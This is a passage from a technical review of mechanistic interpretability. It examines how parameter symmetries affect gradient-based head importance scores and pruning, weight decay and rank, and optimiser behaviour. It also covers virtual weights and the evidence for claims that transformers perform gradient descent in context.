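Kim's main experiments covered 66 cases, each a single layer of a text classifier based on DistilBERT, BERT, ELECTRA or RoBERTa. In each case, he rescaled either the query-key pairs or the value-output pairs of the layer's 12 heads by factors from 0.125 to 10. The classifiers' predicted labels never changed. The table shows how many of the three highest-scoring heads stayed in the top three and how much the average score changed.

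| Score for a head | Top three heads that stayed (median) | New average score divided by old (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 of 3 | 2.98 |
| Change that a gradient step would make to the product of the paired matrices | 1 of 3 | 16.84 |
| Weight norm times gradient norm | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Gradient norm after balancing the paired matrices | 3 of 3 | About 1 |
| Effect of removing the head | 3 of 3 | About 1 |

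The last three scores kept the same top three heads in all 66 cases. The gradient norm was also unreliable in an image classifier and two sizes of GPT-2, where the median number of top three heads that stayed was again one. The top three changed less when the scaling factors were closer to 1. In 324 further runs on DistilBERT, an average of 79% of the top three heads stayed with factors between 0.5 and 2, compared with 51% with factors from 0.125 to 10.

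These changes matter when researchers use gradients to prune a model, which means removing the parts that seem least important. Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from a 144-head ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The original and rescaled versions both started at about 95% accuracy, and their lists of heads to remove differed in only four places. Pruning based on the original weights reduced accuracy to 50.92%, about the same as guessing, while pruning based on the rescaled weights left it at 94.84%.

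The original weights led to the worse choice of heads here, so the scale that training produces isn't automatically the right one for measuring importance. Balancing the paired matrices first led to the same choice for both versions, but Kim warns that this choice can still harm accuracy. A score that passes the rescaling test avoids one source of error but may still be a poor measure of importance.

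### Are trained scales really arbitrary?

One reply is that researchers don't rescale a trained head before studying it. Training produces one member of each family of equivalent weights, and perhaps it produces similar members in every run.

Kim measured eight public text and image models and found that the larger matrix in a query-key pair typically had a norm only about 2% above the smaller one's, and at most 19%. For value-output pairs, the typical difference was 9% and the largest was 43%. Balancing all these pairs would require factors between 0.837 and 1.077, far milder than the experimental ones. Given that range, balancing could reverse the order of two heads only if their combined gradient scores differed by less than about 43%. Scale alone therefore doesn't explain large differences in gradient size between the heads of such models.

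Gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of W_Q and W_K constant, as it does for W_KQ and W_PV. This helps explain why the norms are so close. If the two matrices start with squared norms of 1.1 and 1.0 and training adds 10 to each, the squared norms end at 11.1 and 11.0, and the ratio of the norms falls from 1.05 to 1.005.

Weight decay shrinks the difference in squared norms toward zero. If the training loss includes γ times the sum of squared weights, gradient flow multiplies the difference by e^(−4γt) after time t. Equal norms also give the smallest penalty among rescalings that leave the function unchanged. For example, the weights 8 and 0.5 have the same product as 2 and 2, but their squares sum to 64.25 instead of 8.

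Kim also fine-tuned a DistilBERT model for three epochs (passes through the data) and found that summary measures of imbalance stayed the same to three decimal places. This is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning with a small learning rate may not move the weights far enough to disturb an existing balance.

The reply also has limits. As Kim points out, some methods for storing weights with fewer bits first shift scale between paired matrices, so a public model may no longer have the scales that training gave it. A reference solution has no training history, and equal norms do not determine the rotations of a head's queries and keys.

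### Weight decay and matching ranks

Weight decay can also make paired matrices lose rank together. Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, explains this through the symmetry. In a simple case, two weights u and w affect the output only through their product p, and the loss is ½(p − t)² for some target t. For a given p, the penalty γ(u² + w²) is smallest when u and w have equal size, where it equals 2γ|p|. For positive t, the loss plus penalty is therefore smallest at p = t − 2γ, or at p = 0 if t is below 2γ.

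With γ = 0.1, a product with a target of 1 settles at 0.8, and one with a target of 0.15 settles at exactly zero, where both u and w are zero. If p were a single weight with the penalty γp², decay would only shrink it from 0.15 to 0.125.

For matrices, the same argument applies to the singular values of the product W_KQ. Weight decay removes weak directions from W_KQ. It also removes them from both W_Q and W_K, because the penalty is smallest when neither matrix keeps directions that the product doesn't use. Without weight decay, W_Q and W_K can have different ranks. For example, if W_K has rank one, W_KQ has rank at most one even if W_Q has full rank.

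Ziyin tested the prediction on transformers with one or two attention layers, one head per layer and no feedforward networks. They were trained on 500 in-context regression tasks, each with 49 examples of 100 inputs. Stronger weight decay led to lower ranks, and the ranks of the query and key matrices in each layer closely followed each other during training. The two layers' ranks did not follow each other, as expected if the shared symmetry within each head causes the match. The experiment covers only small networks on one kind of task, but Ding reports that Kobayashi and colleagues found that the underlying balance between query and key matrices holds approximately in Llama 2, a large language model. Ziyin also shows that noisy gradients can favour low rank without any weight decay.

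### Optimisers treat equivalent weights differently

In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim shows that training affects equivalent weights differently. If training instead restored the same balance from any starting scale, one could safely ignore the symmetry in trained models.

In his example, two models compute the same function until one step of Adam makes them differ. Both compute the product ab, with the loss (ab)²/2. One has weights (1, 1) and the other has weights (10, 0.1), so both products are 1. Adam's first step moves each weight by the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first pair becomes (0.99, 0.99), with a product of 0.980, and the second becomes (9.99, 0.09), with a product of 0.899.

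To keep two equivalent models equivalent during training, an optimiser would have to make a matrix's update c times as large when the matrix is c times as large. But the larger matrix has gradients that are c times smaller, so plain gradient descent makes its update c times smaller, and Adam leaves the update about the same. Kim proves that no standard optimiser with one shared learning rate gives equivalent models equivalent updates, because each computes a matrix's update from that matrix's own gradients. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, could do so only if its settings changed too. A weight multiplied by c would need a learning rate c times as large, and both the weight decay and the small constant in Adam's denominator would have to be c times smaller.

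The effect can be large. Kim rescaled the paired matrices in a saved language model with 123.8 million parameters and then resumed training. The rescaling hardly changed the loss at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, was 3.78 higher (worse) than without it. Rebalancing the pairs periodically brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the run without rescaling. Although weight decay favours balance in the long run, training alone didn't correct the imbalance well enough in this run.

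Scale can therefore be evidence about training even when it gives no information about the network's current function. A large gradient is evidence that a matrix will change quickly under a particular optimiser, but much weaker evidence that the matrix matters to what the network computes now.

### Row and column scales

The size of each row or column in a weight matrix also depends on both the function the network computes and an arbitrary scale. In his study of row and column scales, Ding separates the two for channels that a pair of matrices share, such as a coordinate of the queries and keys. For each channel, he adds the logarithms of its relative sizes in the two matrices to get its gain, and subtracts them to get its balance. For example, rescaling can change a channel's sizes from 4 and 1 to 2 and 2, which changes its balance but not its gain.

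In the weight edits mentioned earlier, Ding measured both effects on a single trained model. Removing the balance changed the loss by about one part in ten million, which is rounding error. Making the gains equal raised the loss by 0.14 for queries and keys, 0.07 for values and outputs, and 0.01 for the up and down matrices of the feedforward networks.

Across 12 training runs, the gains varied 14 to 25 times as much as the balances, although the two varied about equally at the start of training. Most of the scale differences that training created between channels therefore affect the network's function. This supports the reply that trained scales aren't arbitrary.

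The size of a single row can still mislead. With rotary positions, rotating the two coordinates of a pair by the same angle in both queries and keys leaves the scores unchanged but alters how size is divided between the two rows. In one of Ding's models, the scales of queries and keys had a correlation of only 0.26 for single rows, but 0.90 when he combined the rows of each rotary pair. Weight decay might explain this, since it favours equal sizes only where queries and keys can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the scores, and here that is possible only for whole pairs. In a similar model without positional encoding, where any invertible matrix can be applied to the queries if the keys are adjusted to compensate, the correlation for single rows was 0.85.

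A row's position in the matrix isn't meaningful by itself either. Ding changed which coordinate pairs rotate at which speed and retrained the model from the same seed. In a representative pair of runs, the scales correlated at 0.98 when he matched rows by rotation speed, but at only 0.01 for queries and 0.06 for keys when he matched them by position.

### Removing redundant parameters first

The test can only check for known symmetries. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) want to remove a wider class of redundancy before looking for structure. They call a network degenerate when many parameter settings implement the same function, and argue that this hides the computation from anyone reading the weights. Multiplying out W_PV already removes one known example of this redundancy.

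They describe three other sources of freedom, which depend on the data:

- The outputs of some units may always be linearly related. Identical units, which can trade outgoing weight, are the simplest case.
- The later layers may respond to some units in linearly related ways. If they use only the sum of two linear units, one can shift incoming weight between those units.
- Several ReLU units may be active on exactly the same inputs. On those inputs they behave like linear units, so one can mix them.

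To count the parameters that matter, Bushnaq and colleagues compare a network with altered copies of itself. The behavioural loss of a copy is the average squared difference between its outputs and the original's on the training data. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose behavioural loss is below ε. The effective parameter count is then

2ε · d log V(ε)/dε.

In simple cases, each parameter that matters contributes a factor of √ε to the volume, which adds 1 to the count. In the uwx example, the weights with low loss form a narrow strip around the curve uw = 1, and the strip's width is proportional to √ε. The count is therefore 1, although the network has two weights. The strip is about seven times narrower near (10, 0.1) than near (1, 1), but for small ε its width is still proportional to √ε, so the count is still 1 and, unlike the sharpness of the minimum, passes the rescaling test.

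The count can depend on how much difference in behaviour, ε, one tolerates. If the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, the first term dominates when the loss is far below 0.0001, and the count is 1. When the loss is well above 0.0001, the second term dominates and the count is ½. Bushnaq and colleagues don't fix a value for ε, but suggest that the variation between random seeds could guide the choice.

They also propose the Interaction Basis, which rewrites a network to remove the first two kinds of freedom. They expect the rewritten network to have fewer interactions between its parts and to be easier to interpret. But these freedoms hold only on the data used to find them, which is a drawback for testing claims. Two units with the same output on every training example may differ on a new one, so the method risks over-correcting.

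### Connections between features

Some researchers try to infer a network's computation from the connections between its features, the patterns that its internal activity represents. They multiply the matrices on the path from one feature to another and call the product a virtual weight. This product doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the vectors in between, so rotating or rescaling the residual stream doesn't change it.

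Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, use a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. If W is the compression matrix, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. Rotating the 20 dimensions changes W but not WᵀW, so the virtual weights of networks trained from different seeds can be compared directly. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks they compared, while the other weights were unrelated between the two. Olah and colleagues call the unrelated weights interference weights, because they arise when features have to share too few dimensions.

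In a more complex toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones wouldn't separate the two kinds. Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, but it illustrates how a virtual weight can pass the rescaling test and be large without doing anything useful.

The same problem appears in a trained language model. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" directly to a possible next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The paper therefore scores each weight by its estimated effect on the model's predictions. By this measure, the "utions" weight is about a thousand times weaker than the strongest weights from "IN". Removing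 the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest scores raises the loss by only 0.01.

Effects are also a safer guide than raw weights when features have no natural scale. If a feature's activity doubles and its outgoing weights halve, its virtual weights to the output look half as important, although their effects haven't changed. Ranking a single feature's outgoing weights is still safe because they all change by the same factor, but comparing raw weights from different features requires a rule that fixes each feature's scale.

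When a softmax follows, even the effect of removing a weight can depend on an arbitrary constant added to all of a source's weights. Suppose a source contributes 1 to the score of answer A and 0 to that of B, with no other contributions. Softmax gives A a probability of 73%, and removing the weight to A reduces this to 50%. Adding 5 to both weights leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but removing the weight to A now reduces A's probability to 0.7%. To prevent this, one can subtract the source's average weight across all answers from each of its weights before removing any.

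## What a match between weights proves

When a trained network matches a reference solution, researchers conclude that it runs the same algorithm. Written out, the argument is:

1. The reference weights run algorithm A.
2. The trained weights equal the reference weights up to a parameter symmetry.
3. A parameter symmetry doesn't change which algorithm a network runs.
4. So the trained network runs A.

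The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each needs qualifying. Even then, the conclusion applies only to networks like the one the researchers compared.

### One layer, several descriptions

For a query x, the single-layer reference solution predicts (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). This formula can be read as gradient descent, where the layer adds up the yᵢxᵢ to get the weights w of a linear model and applies w to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues point out in an appendix that the same formula is a form of kernel smoothing, an older statistical method that adds up the known labels, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query.

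In this form, the two are compatible, because one groups the formula as (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x and the other as Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), which are always equal. A linear attention layer can run in either order with the same weights. So if an algorithm is a particular sequence of operations, this layer's weights don't determine which one it runs.

Most versions of kernel smoothing also divide by the total similarity, so they and a gradient step are competing explanations. Doubling the query's inputs doubles the prediction of a gradient step but doesn't change the prediction of these versions.

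Von Oswald and colleagues argue that the smoothing view is limited because it comes from looking at a single layer. With one example, x = 1 and y = 1, and a step size of 0.5, the first layer predicts 0.5 for x = 1. The second layer works on the remaining error of 0.5 and raises the prediction to 0.75, whereas smoothing the original label again would still give 0.5. Smoothing the remaining error in this way is the same as gradient descent on the squared error.

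A single gradient step from w = 0 doesn't determine the loss either. The gradient of the squared error at that point is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The linear loss −(1/N) Σ yᵢ(w·xᵢ), which has no minimum, has the same gradient everywhere. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) shows that one step on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gives the same sum followed by a softmax over the classes. When von Oswald and colleagues applied one trained layer 50 times, the regression loss fell steadily. This is evidence against the linear loss, because repeated steps on it would have made the predictions grow without limit.

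Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, prove a much more general result. For every softmax attention layer, whatever its weights, there is a model whose prediction after one gradient step equals the layer's output. The model is f(z) = Wφ(z), where φ is a function with φ(k)·φ(q) = exp(k·q). With keys kᵢ, values vᵢ and a number D, the loss is

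−(1/ηD) Σᵢ vᵢ·Wφ(kᵢ).

One step of size η from W = 0 gives W = (1/D) Σ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ. Applying this W to φ(q) gives Σ vᵢ exp(kᵢ·q)/D, which is softmax attention if D is the softmax denominator. But that denominator depends on the query, so each query needs its own loss.

Ren and Liu use this result to study attention, not to test what a network has learned. It would be poor evidence for that, because it holds even for a layer with random weights. The claim that a network runs gradient descent is testable only if the researcher says which model the network trains and on which loss.

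Explanations that seem to conflict can also be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. Wu and colleagues found this for the two earlier accounts of the networks that compose permutations.

### Approximate matches and fitted numbers

Trained weights never equal the reference solution exactly. Researchers tune the reference before comparing the two, so a sceptic could say that a reference with enough adjustable numbers would match any weights.

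This objection is weak for the single layer. With ten inputs, 121 entries of W_KQ and W_PV affect the prediction. The free scale and the fitted step size account for one number each, which leaves 119 numbers that must match the reference. The step size can also be calculated from theory instead of fitted.

The objection is stronger for the five-layer models. Matching them with GD++ took ten fitted numbers, and because the weights usually couldn't be interpolated, the evidence for the match comes from outputs. Tests on new tasks show that the fit didn't depend on the tasks used for tuning. But the five-layer models had a loss close to zero, and any two nearly perfect methods must give nearly the same predictions. Exact least squares would have agreed with them too. A single layer is more informative because it makes large errors, which the reference has to predict.

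Inputs outside the training range can distinguish between the accurate methods. Exact least squares works for inputs of any size, while GD++ with fixed parameters fails when the inputs become too large. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the five-layer models got worse in much the same way as GD++, though the match was looser far from the training range. Some of this agreement comes from the limit on token values that stabilised training, which applied to both models and forced both losses to level off. Moderately larger inputs are the better test because the limit affects them less.

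Researchers can also revise the reference after seeing the results. Von Oswald and colleagues turned to GD++ because plain gradient descent didn't do as well as their trained networks. Testing the revised reference on other architectures is one safeguard. Von Oswald's team trained a twelve-layer network with feedforward layers and four linear attention heads per layer, and it behaved much like twelve steps of GD++. This evidence also comes from outputs, not weights.

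### When a symmetry changes the computation

By definition, a parameter symmetry preserves a network's outputs, but different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, sorting by swapping neighbours and sorting by merging both return the same sorted list. The third premise therefore needs support from the properties of the particular symmetry involved.

That support is good for scale symmetries, because rescaling multiplies each intermediate value by a fixed factor. A true statement about what part of the layer computes therefore stays true, apart from the units.

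Other symmetries can change what the parts do. When each example has only one input, a linear attention layer can score the examples by their labels and add up their inputs, instead of scoring by inputs and adding up labels, and still make the same predictions. But the claim that attention finds examples whose inputs resemble the query's is true only of the version that scores by inputs.

It is less clear whether changing the order of gradient steps changes the algorithm. Two layers with steps of 0.5 and 1.5 compute the same function in either order. Along a direction where the average squared input is 1, a first step of either size halves the error in w, but a step of 1.5 also reverses its sign. Most people would say that both networks run gradient descent, with different schedules. But the first layer overshoots only in the network that takes the larger step first, so someone who claims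 that it overshoots would need to know which network they have. Whether a symmetry preserves "the algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the claim is.

### Several explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether the usual tests of mechanistic explanations single out one explanation. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

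They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answer when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then asked which logic gate each unit in a circuit could stand for, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They didn't count readings that only swapped the labels 0 and 1, so sign conventions don't inflate the total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different ways to build XOR out of simpler gates. For each, they searched for units that could play the role of the intermediate gates. They then replaced the units' activity with the activity from another input and checked that the output changed as it should under the proposed algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

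The large totals partly reflect the counting method, which treats two circuits that differ by one connection as separate. The success of both algorithms in one network is harder to dismiss. The median number of circuit readings also rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

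If a trained network equals the reference up to scale, every explanation that fits the reference also fits the trained network, including explanations the reference's designer never thought of. A weight match can therefore show that "the network runs A" is a correct description, but not that it is the only correct one.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. The researchers note that people who want to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. They acknowledge that their networks are very small, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

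### Softmax and LayerNorm

The clean match between a trained layer and gradient descent depends on leaving out softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single-head softmax layer on the regression task, and it couldn't match the loss of one gradient step.

Their explanation starts with small scores, for which exp(s) is about 1 + s. The s term gives the gradient step, but the 1 adds an average of all the labels. Suppose two examples have labels 3 and 1 and scores 0.1 and −0.1. Half the sum of scores times labels is 0.1, but the softmax head returns 2.10 because it adds the average label, 2.

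A second head with reversed scores can remove it. That head returns 1.90, and subtracting this from 2.10 leaves 0.199, almost exactly twice the 0.1 required for a gradient step. With scores of 1 and −1, the subtraction would give 1.52 instead of 2, so the method is accurate only when the scores are small.

Training produced something close to this. Adding a second head greatly improved the loss, although the layer still had trouble matching gradient descent. Neither head's W_KQ, scaled by the last diagonal entry of its W_PV, was purely diagonal, but the off-diagonal entries of the two scaled matrices almost cancelled, so the sum of the matrices was nearly the diagonal matrix of the reference solution. Such entries can survive training because adding the same small matrix to both heads' W_KQ produces a change that cancels in the subtraction. Comparing either head alone with the reference would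 therefore be misleading.

The cancellation is incomplete even for small scores. Softmax weights depend on how far each score is from the average, so the two heads take a gradient step on inputs with the mean subtracted. For ten examples with ten standard normal inputs, the best such step has about 5% more error than the best ordinary step, which may account for part of the remaining gap.

LayerNorm also made both the loss and the match worse, and extra heads didn't help much. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm destroys information about the inputs and labels. For example, it turns the tokens (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into the same vector. If the last number is the label, the second example should contribute four times as much to a gradient step as the first, but after LayerNorm both contribute the same amount. When the inputs were much larger than in training, though, the models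 with LayerNorm did better than gradient descent, whose fixed step was then far too long.

The reference solution also assumes that each token contains both an example's inputs and its label. When the researchers put the inputs and label in separate tokens, a two-layer model reached the loss of one gradient step, not two. Its first layer seemed to copy each label next to its inputs, so only the second layer could take a gradient step. They couldn't train this model with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax there.

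The paper concludes that gradient descent can explain in-context learning in standard transformers. Its experiments support only the narrower claim that small networks with softmax or LayerNorm approximate a gradient step on this regression task, with visible errors.

### Other tasks and other mechanisms

Softmax can be an advantage in classification. Dragutinović and colleagues trained single-layer models on tasks in which each class has a random centre on a sphere and each example belongs to the class with the nearest centre. Softmax attention did better than linear attention on the harder versions.

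They describe the softmax layer as one step of gradient descent with a kernel that measures how close two inputs are. The layer has two numbers to learn, the width of the kernel and the step size, while a linear layer has only the step size. Trained and constructed models gave similar outputs and responded similarly to changes in the query.

The step size in this description depends on the query and is smaller where many examples lie nearby. This is unusual because in ordinary gradient descent, the model finishes training before it receives a query. The layer's formula is also exactly a weighted average of labels, multiplied by a constant, so kernel smoothing seems the simpler description. Dragutinović and colleagues themselves say that the dependence on nearby points resembles such methods.

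One softmax head works here although it failed at regression, perhaps partly because each task has the same number of examples from every class. The unwanted average of the labels then adds the same amount to every class score, which does not change the final softmax's output.

The same architecture can also learn quite different methods. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can generalise by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself, or it can memorise the K chains and work out which one produced the sequence. Either way, it can use how often single states occur or how often one state follows another, which gives four strategies.

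A network's strategy depended on the number of chains, K, and on how long it had trained. Networks trained on few chains ended up memorising them, while those trained on many generalised by counting which state follows which. At intermediate values of K, a network first generalised and later switched to memorising. A reference solution that matched such a network halfway through training would no longer match it at the end.

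Outputs alone didn't always identify the strategy. With many chains, the networks' predictions early in training resembled those of both single-state strategies, because both strategies predict nearly equal probabilities for all states. To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. They also show that the kind of circuit that memorises transitions can, in some architectures, generalise as well as the counting circuit, so even the best possible predictions on new chains wouldn't reveal which mechanism a network uses.

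### The dispute over language models

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, but suggested that language models use similar mechanisms. Around the same time, Dai and colleagues described in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning. Ren and Liu call that comparison more of a formal resemblance, because the comparison doesn't specify the loss or the training data.

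Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the evidence shows only that some transformer weights can run gradient descent on a given task, not that weights from ordinary language training do. Researchers trained the regression models on the same kind of task they used to test them, whereas language models are trained to predict text, and in-context learning appears as a by-product.

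One of their arguments is that, in a model with the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, the reference key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This argument fails the rescaling test. Moving scale between W_Q and W_K changes the number of weights below a threshold, and rotating the residual stream can reduce the number of zeros in diag(1, 1, 0) from seven to three without changing the network's function. Rank would be a fairer measure.

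They also found that the weights of the language model GPT-J kept changing during training while its in-context learning stayed about the same. This shows that in-context learning doesn't require one particular set of weights, but the symmetries already imply that. The argument would be stronger if they measured how much of the change remains after removing the symmetries.

Shen and colleagues make a much better argument from the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, and so does the regression layer of von Oswald and colleagues. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied noticeably, and more than they did after fine-tuning with two optimisers that can be sensitive to order. So the model doesn't run exact batch gradient descent on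 its examples, whatever its weights look like. It could still run something close to it, with the order of the examples perturbing the result.

They then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples, using four datasets. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the in-context examples. However, fine-tuning runs with different settings also overlapped little with each other, so this measure would count even two runs of gradient descent as not equivalent.

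Fine-tuning a value matrix also only roughly approximates the original proposal, in which the attention layers train a small model that exists only while the network processes its input. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search everywhere such a model might be. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis, which seems fair.

### What each kind of evidence can refute

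As the order experiment shows, one clear disagreement is enough to refute a claim of exact equivalence, which is the main strength of comparing outputs. The comparison requires no theory of symmetries and works on models of any size. But agreement on the tested inputs is weak evidence against rare exceptions. If a network behaves differently on one task in a million, a test with 10,000 random tasks has a 99% chance of missing it.

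Weights can reveal behavior that tests on a limited range of inputs miss. A unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − 5) outputs zero for every input between −1 and 1, so no test in that range would detect it, but it is visible in the weights. If a network's weights match the claimed weights exactly, up to a known symmetry, the network behaves as claimed on every input, including untested ones. A mismatch refutes the claim only when a uniqueness theorem rules out other weights that compute the same function.

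Interventions, which change an internal value while the network runs, can refute claims about what a part of the network does. Output tests cannot distinguish the two one-input layers described earlier, which make the same predictions although only one scores examples by their labels. If a researcher uses a false label to compute the attention scores but leaves the values unchanged, only that layer's prediction changes. Interventions can also test the claim that a two-layer network takes two gradient steps. If it does, each example's label slot should hold the remaining error between the layers, and changing that number should change the final prediction by the amount the second step implies.

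Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since two different algorithms passed in the XOR network. Interventions also cannot answer some questions. Most attention code computes the scores xᵢ·x but never the fitted weights w, so a researcher can overwrite a score but not w. Code that adds up the yᵢxᵢ first computes w instead of the scores, so a researcher can overwrite only w. Both programs use the same trained weights.
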